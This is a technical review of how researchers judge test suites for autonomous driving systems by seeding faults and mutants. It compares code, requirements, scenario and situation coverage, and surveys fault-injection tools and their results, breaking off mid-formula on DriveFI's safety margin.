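# Evaluating test adequacy criteria for autonomous driving systems through fault injection and mutation

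## How seeded faults are used to judge a test suite

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for judging whether a set of tests is sufficient. For an autonomous driving system, the software that handles an automated vehicle's perception, planning and control, the rule usually measures how much the tests cover, such as how many lines of code or combinations of junction and weather. High coverage does not guarantee that the tests would catch a defect. Software engineers can check this by putting known defects into the software and counting how many the tests expose. They have done this with ordinary programs since the 1970s, but experiments on driving systems are newer and few.

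Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries about how they decide that testing is finished. The interviewees cited a mix of requirements, collision and success rates, accumulated mileage, certification results and engineering experience, and two also mentioned limits on time and resources. None reported an established method for telling when the tests cover enough of the driving conditions that matter. The sample is small, and seven of the nine interviews were arranged through the researchers' own contacts. However, Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes the same gap in research, which lacks a systematic, objective criterion for when to stop generating simulated tests.

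### The driving system and the simulated drive

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the stages of the older design for a driving system, a chain of modules. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks out the drivable road. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a trajectory for the car, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking commands. In open systems such as Apollo and Autoware, each module publishes its output as messages under a named topic, and any module that needs the output subscribes to that topic. Planning, for example, receives the boxes that perception has drawn around detected objects. An experimenter can therefore alter one module or one message without changing the rest.

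An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single jointly trained model that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez identify the turning point as Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, in which one neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that these systems still have internal structure, and are called end-to-end because their parts are coupled around the final driving behaviour. The difference from the chain matters for fault seeding because methods that break lines of code or corrupt messages only work where those lines and messages exist.

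A test of either design is often a drive in a simulator, which is cheaper than a drive on the road and endangers nobody. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) divides the test setup into three tools. A test case generator supplies the initial state, including the vehicles' positions. The simulator then advances the world in small steps, and at each step the car's actions affect what it meets next. Finally, an oracle checks the record of the drive against stated properties, such as the absence of collisions.

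In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use "scenario" to mean the record written as a sequence (q₀, s₀), (q₁, s₁), …, (qₙ, sₙ), where q is the state of the car under test and s is the state of the objects around it. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) use "scenario" only for a sequence of events set in advance, and "situation" when a test fixes only the starting state and the rules for what may happen next. Hawkins and Alexander's usage is more convenient for comparing ways of choosing tests.

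Song and colleagues' interviewees thought that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control could still be unfit for testing perception, which depends on lighting, shadows and reflections that are hard to reproduce. If the simulator never produces glare, a fault that appears only in glare will survive every test suite, whatever criterion the testers used.

### Faults, failures and oracles

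"Bug" is too vague a word for counting. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the system's external service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A fault is the cause of an error and lies dormant until it produces one.

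Running faulty code is necessary to expose a fault but far from sufficient, as one of the faults that Hawkins and Alexander planted in a simple simulated car shows. While overtaking, the car fails to keep turning towards its target waypoint. If there is nothing to overtake, the fault stays dormant. If the car overtakes on a straight road, the waypoint may lie dead ahead, so nothing goes wrong. On a bend, the car would hold the wrong heading, which is an error, but it might complete the manoeuvre and recover before reaching the edge of the road. Testers can observe a failure only if the car leaves the road, hits something or otherwise misbehaves.

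Research-grade driving software also crashes when no fault has been seeded. An experimenter has to separate these background failures from the ones that a seeded fault causes.

A test oracle must also detect the failure. Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. A perfect oracle, which always gives the right answer, is out of reach in all but the most trivial cases, so testers use partial ones. Some apply fixed rules. For example, according to *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), simulation studies widely use departure from the lane bounds to decide whether a test passes. Others compare the system's behaviour with that of an earlier version of the same software.

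Both failed and passed tests can mislead. Li and colleagues describe false rejection, where another vehicle cuts in so abruptly that no car with the same brakes could have avoided a collision, yet the test counts it as the system's failure. They also describe false acceptance, where, for example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without changing speed. A reckless driving system would pass this test as well as a careful one.

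### Adequacy criteria and their two uses

The standard definition of an adequacy criterion comes from ordinary software testing. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines it as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, its specification s and a test suite t. If the function returns true or false, it is a stopping rule, and testing may end once the value is true. If it returns a number between 0 and 1, it measures how adequate the suite is. A threshold, such as 0.9, turns the measure into a stopping rule.

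Statement coverage, the simplest kind, is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute at least once. As a stopping rule, it is met only when they have executed every statement. Coverage in general is the share of some defined set of items that a suite has exercised. For a driving system, the items can be statements, neurons in a network or situations on the road. Coverage does not depend on whether the tests passed, so a suite that executes every statement has 100% statement coverage even if its oracle would accept any drive.

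In the mid-1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion strong enough that any program passing an adequate suite would have to be correct. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets the two conditions Goodenough and Gerhart had set, and the field settled for practical approximations. Two decades later, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between any particular criterion and the correctness of the tested software was still unclear. Researchers therefore use experiments with known faults to gather evidence for a link that theory has not established.

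Testers can use a criterion to score an existing suite or to guide the generation of a new one. Zhu and colleagues regard the two uses as mathematically equivalent, because a generator, as they define it, produces exactly the suites that the scoring rule accepts. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* observes, however, that in practice testers care mostly about what additional tests the uncovered items suggest, and less about whether they are done. For example, Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, use coverage counts to steer a driving-test generator towards the conditions that have come up least often.

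A coverage-guided generator produces only one of the many test suites that would satisfy its coverage criterion, and that suite may include more long routes or busy maps for reasons unrelated to the criterion. If the suite finds many faults, that doesn't show that a coverage score would predict how well another suite, such as one drawn from recorded traffic, finds them, so using coverage to score test suites requires separate evidence.

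### The basic experiment

Zhu and colleagues give the general form of the experiment for any number of programs and criteria. Cut down to one driving system and one criterion, with a baseline for comparison, it goes like this:

1. The experimenters prepare several faulty versions of the driving system, each with one known fault.
2. They build a test suite by the criterion, for instance by keeping only those drives that add to coverage.
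3. They build another suite by a baseline method, often random generation, at the same cost.
4. They run both suites on every faulty version, and on the unmodified system to see what goes wrong anyway.
5. They work out the share of the seeded faults that each suite exposed, then repeat the procedure with fresh suites, because a single pair may differ by luck.

A raw detection rate means little without a baseline. A suite that exposes 80% of the seeded faults may be excellent, or the faults may be so obvious that any short drive would reveal them.

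Equal cost is hard to arrange because experimenters can match the number of drives, the distance or the computing time, and the choice can alter the result. Hawkins and Alexander matched computing time, and the random generator generally completed more drives because its routes tended to be shorter. Suite size affected the result in a 1993 experiment on ordinary software by Frankl and Weiss, which Zhu and colleagues review. Frankl and Weiss compared branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch in the code, with a more demanding criterion that follows each variable from where it receives a value to where the program uses it. They generated many suites for each criterion and estimated the probability that a suite would reveal an error. The more demanding criterion did better on five of nine small programs, but on four when they compared suites of similar size.

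Zhu and colleagues list three things that can invalidate such an experiment. The programs may be too few or too unusual. The particular tests may have good or bad properties unrelated to the method that produced them, which repetition guards against. And the faults may be unrepresentative because they are too easy or too hard to detect, or are of a type that favors one criterion. More computing time helps only with the second problem. A thousand repetitions on one toy car with the same seven faults would give a precise result for that car and those faults, but the result might not hold for others.

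### Mutants and the mutation score

Experimenters have long planted faults by hand. In a technique called error seeding, they used the results to estimate how many real faults remained. If testers find a share r of the planted faults and f real ones, the estimated total number of real faults is f/r. For example, if they find 15 of 20 planted faults and 30 real ones, r is 0.75 and the estimated total is about 40, which leaves about ten real faults still to be found. This estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Zhu and colleagues report that they are generally much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low.

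Mutation testing plants faults more systematically. It uses mutation operators, which are mechanical rules for changing a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or deleting a statement. Each application of an operator produces a mutant, a copy of the program with one small change. A test kills the mutant if it produces a different result on the mutant than on the original. For a driving system, "different" needs a careful definition because, as Shin notes, simulators can give varying results even when the software has not changed.

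Some mutants are impossible to kill. If an operator changes "speed greater than zero" to "speed not equal to zero" in code where speed is never negative, the program behaves exactly as before. This is an equivalent mutant, and counting it against a suite would be unfair. The mutation score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The number of equivalent mutants is hard to determine because no general procedure can decide whether a given mutant is equivalent. People therefore have to inspect the surviving mutants, which Zhu and colleagues consider perhaps a major part of the work in mutation testing. In experiments on small programs in the early 1990s, an average of 8.8% of mutants were equivalent.

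To see how the score works, suppose experimenters make ten mutants of a driving system, one of them equivalent, and run two test suites that each take ten hours of computing. Suite A follows a coverage criterion and suite B is random.

| Mutants | Suite A (coverage-guided) | Suite B (random) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | killed | killed |
| 5 and 6 | killed | survived |
| 7 | survived | killed |
| 8 and 9 | survived | survived |
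| 10 (equivalent) | survived | survived |
| Mutation score | 6/9 = 67% | 5/9 = 56% |

Suite A exposed one more of these nine faults than suite B with this amount of testing, a lead of eleven percentage points. The suites disagreed on only three mutants, and a two-to-one split is the narrowest lead possible with three. Another random suite might well reverse it. A also did not kill every mutant that B killed, since it missed mutant 7. Together the suites killed seven of the nine.

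Neither suite kills mutants 8 and 9. Both suites may be weak in the same place, or the experimenters may have failed to recognise two more equivalent mutants. If these two are equivalent, the scores become 6/7 (86%) and 5/7 (71%). The ranking stays the same because both suites share a denominator, but suite A would now pass an adequacy threshold of 80%. A mistake about equivalence can therefore change whether a suite meets an absolute threshold without changing how the two suites compare. Neither score estimates the share of real faults that a suite would find, still less how safely the car drives.

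A real experiment has to settle several questions whose answers the example assumed. The experimenters must choose which criterion guides suite A and what it counts, which faults to seed, and in which part of the driving system to seed them. They must also decide whether a test has detected a fault when the faulty car drives a little differently from the original but hits nothing. Finally, they must judge how far the result, whether or not suite A does better, applies to faults that nobody seeded.

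## Coverage criteria for driving systems and the case for situation coverage

Coverage criteria for driving systems differ mainly in what they count. A test suite can score well on one criterion and badly on another, so the choice of criterion determines which gaps testers notice.

### What each criterion counts

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests execute. It can count statements, branches, and the separate conditions inside a decision. For example, a decision to brake might require both that an object is close and that it is in the car's path. The aircraft software standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage for the most critical programs. This coverage is complete only when tests have shown that each condition can change the decision on its own.

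Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the network runs the same few lines of arithmetic on every camera image. Neuron coverage instead counts the neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

Requirements coverage counts how many requirements in the written specification testers have checked. For example, the specification might require the car to command full braking within a tenth of a second of detecting a solid object on a collision course. Testers cover this requirement by checking, to some agreed standard, that the car complies.

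Scenario coverage counts sequences of events, such as changing lanes or following another vehicle, from a list drawn up in advance. The list may come from recorded traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes an experiment that extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from a set of driving recordings and reached 100% coverage under certain conditions. That percentage is relative to the recordings, so a type of vehicle that never appeared in them would not lower it.

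Situation coverage counts the situations tested. A situation specifies a starting state and some rules, but not the order of events. For example, "a slow lorry ahead on a narrow road in the rain" can unfold in many ways because what happens next depends partly on the car under test.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers use these terms inconsistently. In *SCOUT* (2025), for example, "scenario coverage" means how much of the possible range of conditions, behaviours and hazards a dataset contains, which is closer to situation coverage.

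### A hard case: overtaking an over-wide vehicle

Hawkins and Alexander illustrate the limits of code and requirements coverage with a car overtaking an over-wide vehicle, such as a lorry carrying a prefabricated house. Suppose the car's motion-control code has no logic for unusual widths and no requirement mentions them. Tests with ordinary traffic can still cover every requirement and execute every statement, since the missing logic has no statements to execute. A car that hit the house in a test would violate a general rule against collisions, but that rule doesn't prompt testers to include an over-wide vehicle.

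Neuron coverage might rise if a test included the house, because the image is unusual. However, a tester who finds a neuron that has never fired can't tell which road situation would make it fire. The fault may also lie outside the network, in a planner that receives the lorry's correct dimensions but doesn't use them.

A scenario list includes a case only if somebody thought of it. Hawkins and Alexander expect such lists to be fairly short and to cover each scenario narrowly, but much of the interesting behaviour begins after the car leaves the expected course.

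Situation coverage doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because it depends on what the testers list. If they list vehicle width as a variable, the coverage report will show an empty entry for "wider than its lane", even if no developer considered that case. But if they list only cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians, an ordinary lorry will fill the lorry entry and the fault will stay hidden.

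### The 2015 argument and its weak points

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, made the case for this criterion for autonomous robots in general, including cars. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many dangerous faults are failures to deal with some external situation.
2. Coverage of the system or its requirements cannot direct testers to a situation that nobody designed for.
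3. Listing situations is an indirect way of defining tests, so the people who do it are less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes.
4. Tests that cover the situations should therefore expose such faults.

Alexander and colleagues illustrate a failure to deal with a situation using a hypothetical delivery robot that swerves off a fast road in cold weather to avoid a pile-up. The robot predicts that it will skid to a halt on grass, but the grass is covered in snow, which its designers never considered. It slides towards a group of children, even though every component may have worked as specified.

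Bug records suggest that many faults are more mundane. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driving system. The largest group, 31%, concerned the interface with particular car models, and another 26% concerned planning and control. A broken interface can show up on an empty road in good weather. The survey also covers a study of 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, whose root causes included algorithms, data and memory. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), changes to path planning made up only 23% of the fixes across those two systems. But bug records include only faults that developers have noticed, and their counts give trivial and lethal bugs equal weight. If a robot's software doesn't account for snow, there may be no bug report about it until the first winter. The records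 are therefore evidence against the claim that most faults are of this kind, but many dangerous faults still could be.

A different objection to the claim about requirements is that engineers can look for hazards before they write the requirements. If a safety analysis identifies over-wide vehicles as a hazard, engineers add a requirement for them, and requirements coverage then leads testers to include them. Alexander and colleagues call testing based on safety analysis "a strong rival". They reply that most such analysis is done manually on paper and scales poorly to complex combinations of events, while a computer can generate thousands of combinations. They also concede that they cannot answer the objection convincingly, because developers are unlikely to share data on which faults each kind of testing missed. How much situation coverage adds probably depends on how good the safety analysis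 was.

The idea that people who list situations will make different mistakes from developers is the hardest to defend. Alexander and colleagues themselves cite an experiment that shows how easily people share blind spots. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. They ran each version on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than if their errors had been independent. On some inputs, eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

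The students all worked from one specification, whereas listing what exists on the road is a different task from programming a car, so there is some reason to expect testers and developers to overlook different things. In practice, though, their lists tend to come from the same sources. Tahir and Alexander drew their situation space from published descriptions of the conditions in which automated vehicles operate, including one from the US road safety regulator. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), the most widely adopted model of this kind has six layers: the shape of the road, its fixtures and traffic rules, temporary changes, anything that moves, surrounding conditions such as weather, and digital information. Developers who design to the same list as the testers will miss whatever it omits. Neither the 2015 report nor Hawkins and Alexander's later study measured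 whether the two groups' oversights differ.

Even with a complete list of situations, testers would expose faults only if they chose the right tests from it, and that depends on how they divide them up.

### How to build a situation space

Each axis of a situation space is something that varies, such as the weather, and its bins are the values or ranges that the testers choose to distinguish, such as dry, wet and icy. A cell combines one bin from each axis, and situation coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test.

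In a small example for a simulated car, Alexander and colleagues simplify every junction so that roads can leave it only to the north, south, east or west. Each road is either present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 15 without the case of no roads: four dead ends, six junctions of two roads, four T-junctions and a crossroads. The second axis is the kind of road user the car must deal with: a car, a bicycle, a heavy goods vehicle or a pedestrian.

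If the tests must include each of the 15 junction shapes and each of the 4 kinds of road user at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover, whereas covering every combination of the two requires 15 × 4 = 60. Alexander and colleagues think the shorter list is probably not very useful. For example, a car that misjudges how long a lorry takes to clear a junction could pass a test with a lorry on a straight road and a test with a bicycle at that junction, which would cover both items without exposing the fault.

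With more than two axes, a middle option is to cover every pair of bins from different axes. The table extends the example with three behaviour profiles for the other road user (expert, substandard and drunk), four weather conditions and two light conditions.

| Axes in the space | Each axis separately | All pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction (15), road user (4) | 19 | 60 | 60 |
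| + behaviour profile (3) | 22 | 117 | 180 |
| + weather (4) | 26 | 205 | 720 |
| + light (2) | 28 | 257 | 1,440 |

The number of boxes in the first column comes from adding the numbers of bins on the axes, and the number in the last column comes from multiplying them. Covering every pair takes fewer tests than there are pairs, because one test with five axes covers ten of them. It still takes at least 60 tests, since each combination of junction and road user needs its own. But a suite that covers every pair can miss a fault that appears only with a lorry at a crossroads in snow. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, covering pairs or triples of only the most influential factors and adding tests at the boundaries between bins.

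Finer bins also increase the number of combinations. Alexander and colleagues say a real application would need at least eight road directions, and perhaps 16. Eight directions give 255 junction shapes instead of 15, which raises the total from 1,440 to 24,480.

Tahir and Alexander's situation space has eight weather and road-surface axes with six bins each, plus 12 ways for two vehicles to meet at a T-junction, which gives about 20 million combinations. Each simulated drive took their computer roughly a minute and a half, so covering every combination once would take more than 50 years. Their generator instead looks for the least-used bins on each axis separately. This balances fog levels and junction encounters, but it does not ensure that the thickest fog is tested with the most dangerous encounter. Hawkins and Alexander did use full combinations, but with only three axes, all map distances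 divided into six levels, for a total of 216 combinations.

Testers can also shrink a space by removing combinations that are impossible or irrelevant. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) does this for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Simplifying two variables cut 55,296,000 combinations to 192,000, and further constraints left 76,416. The available data contained 2,001 of these, a coverage of 2.6%. Coverage was 3.4% before the further constraints, and it fell because they removed a larger share of the combinations in the data than of the whole space. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers arrived at the total.

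The total number of situations can even depend on the tests. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid for a warehouse vehicle built from four yes/no questions: whether it is passing through a door, and whether there is an obstacle, a person or another vehicle nearby. Any of the 16 resulting situations that did not occur during testing are left out of the final grid, so coverage calculated from that grid would always be 100%. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that this could omit rare but dangerous situations.

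Testers can mark a situation as covered before the drive, based on what is on the map, or afterwards, based on what happened. If they do it beforehand, a map with a lorry and a crossroads counts as covering "lorry at a crossroads" even if the car never meets the lorry there. Checking afterwards is more accurate, but the simulator has to recognise the encounter, and a test generator can't easily guarantee that it will occur.

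### What one test per cell can miss

Testing a cell once makes sense if the car either handles every member of the cell or fails on every one, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. This hypothesis can easily be false. In their example, a car turns right just as a lorry turns left, and the car doesn't allow for the time the lorry needs or the swing of its back wheels. The fault appears only when the two vehicles arrive from particular directions with particular timing. The 60 boxes specify neither, so, they write, "you could tick all sixty boxes without running suitable cases."

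Research on ordinary software has worked out what follows when cells are mixed. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, compare partition testing, which takes tests from every cell, with random testing, which draws the same number from the whole space. If a share θᵢ of the members of cell i cause a failure and cell i receives nᵢ tests, the chance of at least one failure is

partition testing: 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

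random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

where k is the number of cells, θ is the share of failing members in the whole space and n is the total number of tests.

Assuming for now that the 60 cells are the same size and only one contains a fault, we can compare partition testing, with one test per cell, to 60 random tests. If every member of the faulty cell fails, partition testing is certain to find the fault, while random testing has a 64% chance. If half of the members fail, the chances are 50% and 39%. If one in twenty fails, they are 5.0% and 4.9%, so partitioning has almost no advantage.

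Cells of unequal size can make matters much worse. Suppose one cell contains half of all situations, a tenth of the situations in it fail, and no other cell has failures. One test in that cell has a 10% chance of finding the fault. About 30 of the 60 random tests would fall in that cell, and the chance that at least one fails is 95%.

Chen and colleagues report that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all cells are the same size and receive the same number of tests. They also cite Weyuker and Jeng's observation that it is extremely unusual for every cell to be uniform. Gutjahr (1999) offers some support for partition testing, which compares better with random testing when the analysis allows for uncertainty about failure rates. Earlier analyses treated these rates as known, which favours random testing.

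The expectation that covering situations will expose faults therefore depends on drawing the cells so that failures cluster in a few of them. Alexander and colleagues accept this, writing that a metric has little value without a theory of why its divisions matter. They suggest basing that theory on past accidents and near misses with similar systems, an abstract model of the robot, or a systematic breakdown of its environment. They also propose seeding faults to test the criterion. Hawkins and Alexander, and later Tahir and Alexander, did this with simulated cars and found that situation coverage had little or no advantage over random generation in the number of faults exposed.

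### How much researchers use it

Situation coverage was the least common of three criteria in a literature review that included papers up to August 2019. The review, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2020), started with 125 articles and kept the 26 that used some form of coverage. Twelve used requirements coverage, eight scenario coverage and six situation coverage. Nearly half of the 26 didn't name their criterion, so the reviewers inferred it. They also included work on other robots because so few papers dealt with cars. The counts reflect what a small field was doing by 2019 and don't measure which criterion finds more faults.

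Opinion on coverage criteria remains divided. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* describes situation coverage and coverage of combinations as "tractable proxies" for a number of tests too large to run. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), however, holds that no meaningful coverage criteria exist to guide the choice of tests for autonomous vehicles.

### Situation coverage in generated worlds

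Newer simulators include world models, neural networks that generate the scene as the car drives through it. They can produce unusual situations on request, but they make mistakes. A tester may ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get daytime traffic with no pedestrians. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coverage measure that accounts for such mistakes.

For each axis d, such as the type of interaction or the level of risk, WM-Cov divides the number of bins that the drives reached by the number of bins on the axis. It then combines the axes with a score for pairs:

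coverage = α × (w₁Cov₁ + w₂Cov₂ + …) + (1 − α) × Cov_pair

The weights w sum to 1, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the balance between single axes and pairs. In the junction example, a suite might cover 12 of the 15 shapes, all four kinds of road user and 30 of the 60 pairs. With equal weights and α at 0.5, single-axis coverage is 0.9, pair coverage is 0.5 and the total is 0.7.

WM-Cov separately records what the tester requested, what the simulator produced and which of the resulting drives are valid evidence. For example, a collision with a vehicle that plausibly fails to give way is a valid failure, while an emergency stop caused by a gap in the simulator's map is an artefact. Repeats of the same failure count only once towards diversity. The method then selects drives by weighing new coverage, risk and realism against repetition and the chance of artefacts.

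Cui and colleagues tried it on 1,219 events from a traffic simulation, of which 690 were artefacts. Each selection rule could pick 100 events.

| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone did only slightly better than chance, and most of the events it picked had no value as evidence. WM-Cov found almost as many valid failures as the risk-only rule and covered far more of the space. It selected no artefacts, but this is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because its selection formula penalises events already labelled as artefacts. The labels also need to be interpreted with care. In a check of 141 events, the labellers agreed perfectly on which were artefacts but gave the same label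 to only 41% of the events, mainly because they disagreed about duplicates.

In a second experiment, Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to a world-model simulator with two planners, and 304 produced complete drives. The simulator completed 174 of 180 five-second drives, but only 130 of 180 drives of 7.5 seconds. Counting requests instead of completed drives would have overstated the coverage. Cui and colleagues seeded no faults in the driving systems, so the results concern which simulated events should count toward coverage and do not show whether a suite with a higher WM-Cov score finds more defects.

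High coverage can also come from tests that hardly challenge the car. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a straight two-lane road. Some moved at random, some stepped out when the car came close, and others used learning or planning to get in its way. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Random pedestrians scored high on situation coverage. But with one pedestrian per test, only 3.8% of their tests were interesting, compared with 16% for pedestrians that had learned by trial and error. With five pedestrians, the figures were 23% and 40%.

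Part of that contrast arises because the simulator ended each test as soon as it became interesting, which left the more effective pedestrians less time to generate new situations. Franco-Vivo also ignored whether the car passed or failed, and seeded no faults. Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, seeded faults in the flight controller of a simulated mine drone, but selected situations by estimated risk rather than by how much of the space they covered.

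## Where faults are placed in a driving system

Experimenters can put a fault almost anywhere in a driving system, from a line of code to the list of objects that perception passes to planning. Faults in each place can represent some real defects but not others. Whether a result is good or bad can depend on the purpose of the experiment.

### Testing the car or testing the tests

Fault injection and mutation analysis both deliberately introduce faults into a system. Fault injection usually tests whether the car can withstand a disturbance, such as a failing sensor, while mutation analysis measures whether a test suite detects a defect.

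A camera that drops frames can serve either purpose. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports results from a test bench that runs the driving software on a real onboard computer and simulates everything around it. The table shows how often a modular driving system completed three manoeuvres as it lost more camera frames.

| Frames lost | Following a vehicle | Taking a bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
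| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

If the experiment is interpreted as fault injection, these figures describe how well the car tolerates lost frames. It tolerates them well when following another vehicle and badly when overtaking, and a drive without a failure is a good result.

Now suppose that a bug in the camera software loses 5% of the frames, and the developers want to know whether their tests would catch it. If drives fail independently and only because of this bug, ten drives behind another vehicle have a 19% chance of producing at least one failure, and ten overtaking drives have a 95% chance. A drive without a failure is now a bad result, because the test did not reveal a bug that was present.

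Like an equivalent mutant, a fault may never cause a failure, because the car tolerates it in every drive. Experimenters can rule this out by finding one drive in which the fault causes a failure.

### Source code and configuration parameters

Mutation of source code works on a driving system as it does on any other program. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to discard the tests that the original program fails and run the rest on each mutant. Mutation operators imitate programmers' slips, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten line. For example, an operator might turn a plus into a minus where the planner calculates the gap to the car ahead. The faults that Hawkins and Alexander planted by hand, such as the failure to keep turning towards a waypoint, also concern the car's driving logic.

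Small edits to existing lines resemble missing features much less closely. For example, changing a sign cannot reproduce the fault in a planner that was never written to consider over-wide vehicles. Code mutation also has little effect on what a neural network has learned.

Configuration parameters are numbers that the code reads but does not calculate, such as the position and angle of each camera on the car. Yuan and Kurdahi's test bench can shift these values to imitate a camera that is poorly calibrated or has been knocked out of line. An error of two degrees in a camera's angle shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by about 1.7 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong part of the road. Such changes are easy to make and to vary in size, but they cannot represent a mistake in the code that uses the numbers, or a case for which the developers provided no parameter.

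### Sensor data

A tool injects a sensor fault by intercepting the signal on its way to the driving software and replacing it. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) defines eight such faults. In its formulas, h(t) is the healthy signal at time t and f(t) is the faulty one. The examples in the table are for a speed sensor.

| Fault | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
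| Gain | f(t) = g × h(t) | Every reading is 10% too high |
| Offset | f(t) = h(t) + b | Every reading is 2 m/s too high |
| Stuck-at | f(t) = b | The reading stays at 15 m/s |
| Delay | f(t) = h(t − τ) | The reading is half a second old |
| Noise | f(t) = h(t) + n(t) | The reading jitters |
| Packet loss | f(t) = h(t) with probability p, otherwise zero or undefined | Some readings never arrive |
| Drift | f(t) = h(t) + d(t) | The error grows over time |
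| Spike | f(t) = h(t) + s(t) | The reading briefly jumps |

These formulas imitate worn, loose or badly connected sensors. They do not cover defects where the sensor reading is correct but the software mishandles it.

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) is an early fault injection tool designed to test a whole vehicle, because earlier work had studied its components separately. Jha and colleagues tried it on a neural network that drove a simulated car using one front camera. The tool could alter camera images, corrupt control commands, add noise to the network's weights, and delay or drop its output. It reported the share of missions completed, traffic violations and accidents per kilometre, and the time from a fault to the first violation.

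Violations per kilometre rose significantly when AVFI delayed the network's commands. The longest delay Jha and colleagues discuss is 30 frames, or two seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time. They call these results preliminary. The experiments measured how well the car handled faults and did not compare test suites.

### Hardware and computation

Radiation can flip a bit inside a processor and change a number during a calculation. *Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that flips bits in the processors running Nvidia's driving system. It also corrupts software variables, so experimenters can follow an error from the chip to the car's movements.

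Kayotee labels a fault "masked" if every monitored value stays within the range seen in fault-free runs. Otherwise, the fault may crash or hang the software, or silently corrupt a value. A corrupted value may then reach the steering or brakes and bring the car too close to something. Because Nvidia's system is proprietary, the researchers published the method without results. They also note that Kayotee does not systematically evaluate software bugs.

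*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor tool, DriveFI, and includes results for Nvidia's system as well as Baidu's Apollo. The researchers ran 2,400 simulated drives of Nvidia's system with random bit flips in the graphics processor. The fault silently changed the commands to the car in 1.9% of the drives and crashed or hung the software in 7.35%. None led to a safety hazard, defined as coming within a metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or straying more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. They report no hazards from 5,000 random injections in all.

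None of the injected faults caused a hazard, mainly because a driving system recalculates its commands many times a second, so fresh sensor data soon replaces a wrong value. Filters also smooth out sudden changes, and at most moments there is nothing nearby to hit. This is a reassuring result for fault injection. But mutation analysis using the same definition of a hazard would give the test drives a score of zero, even though they might have been good at exposing a lasting defect.

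Jha and colleagues therefore looked for the moments when a single wrong value would matter. They calculated a safety margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

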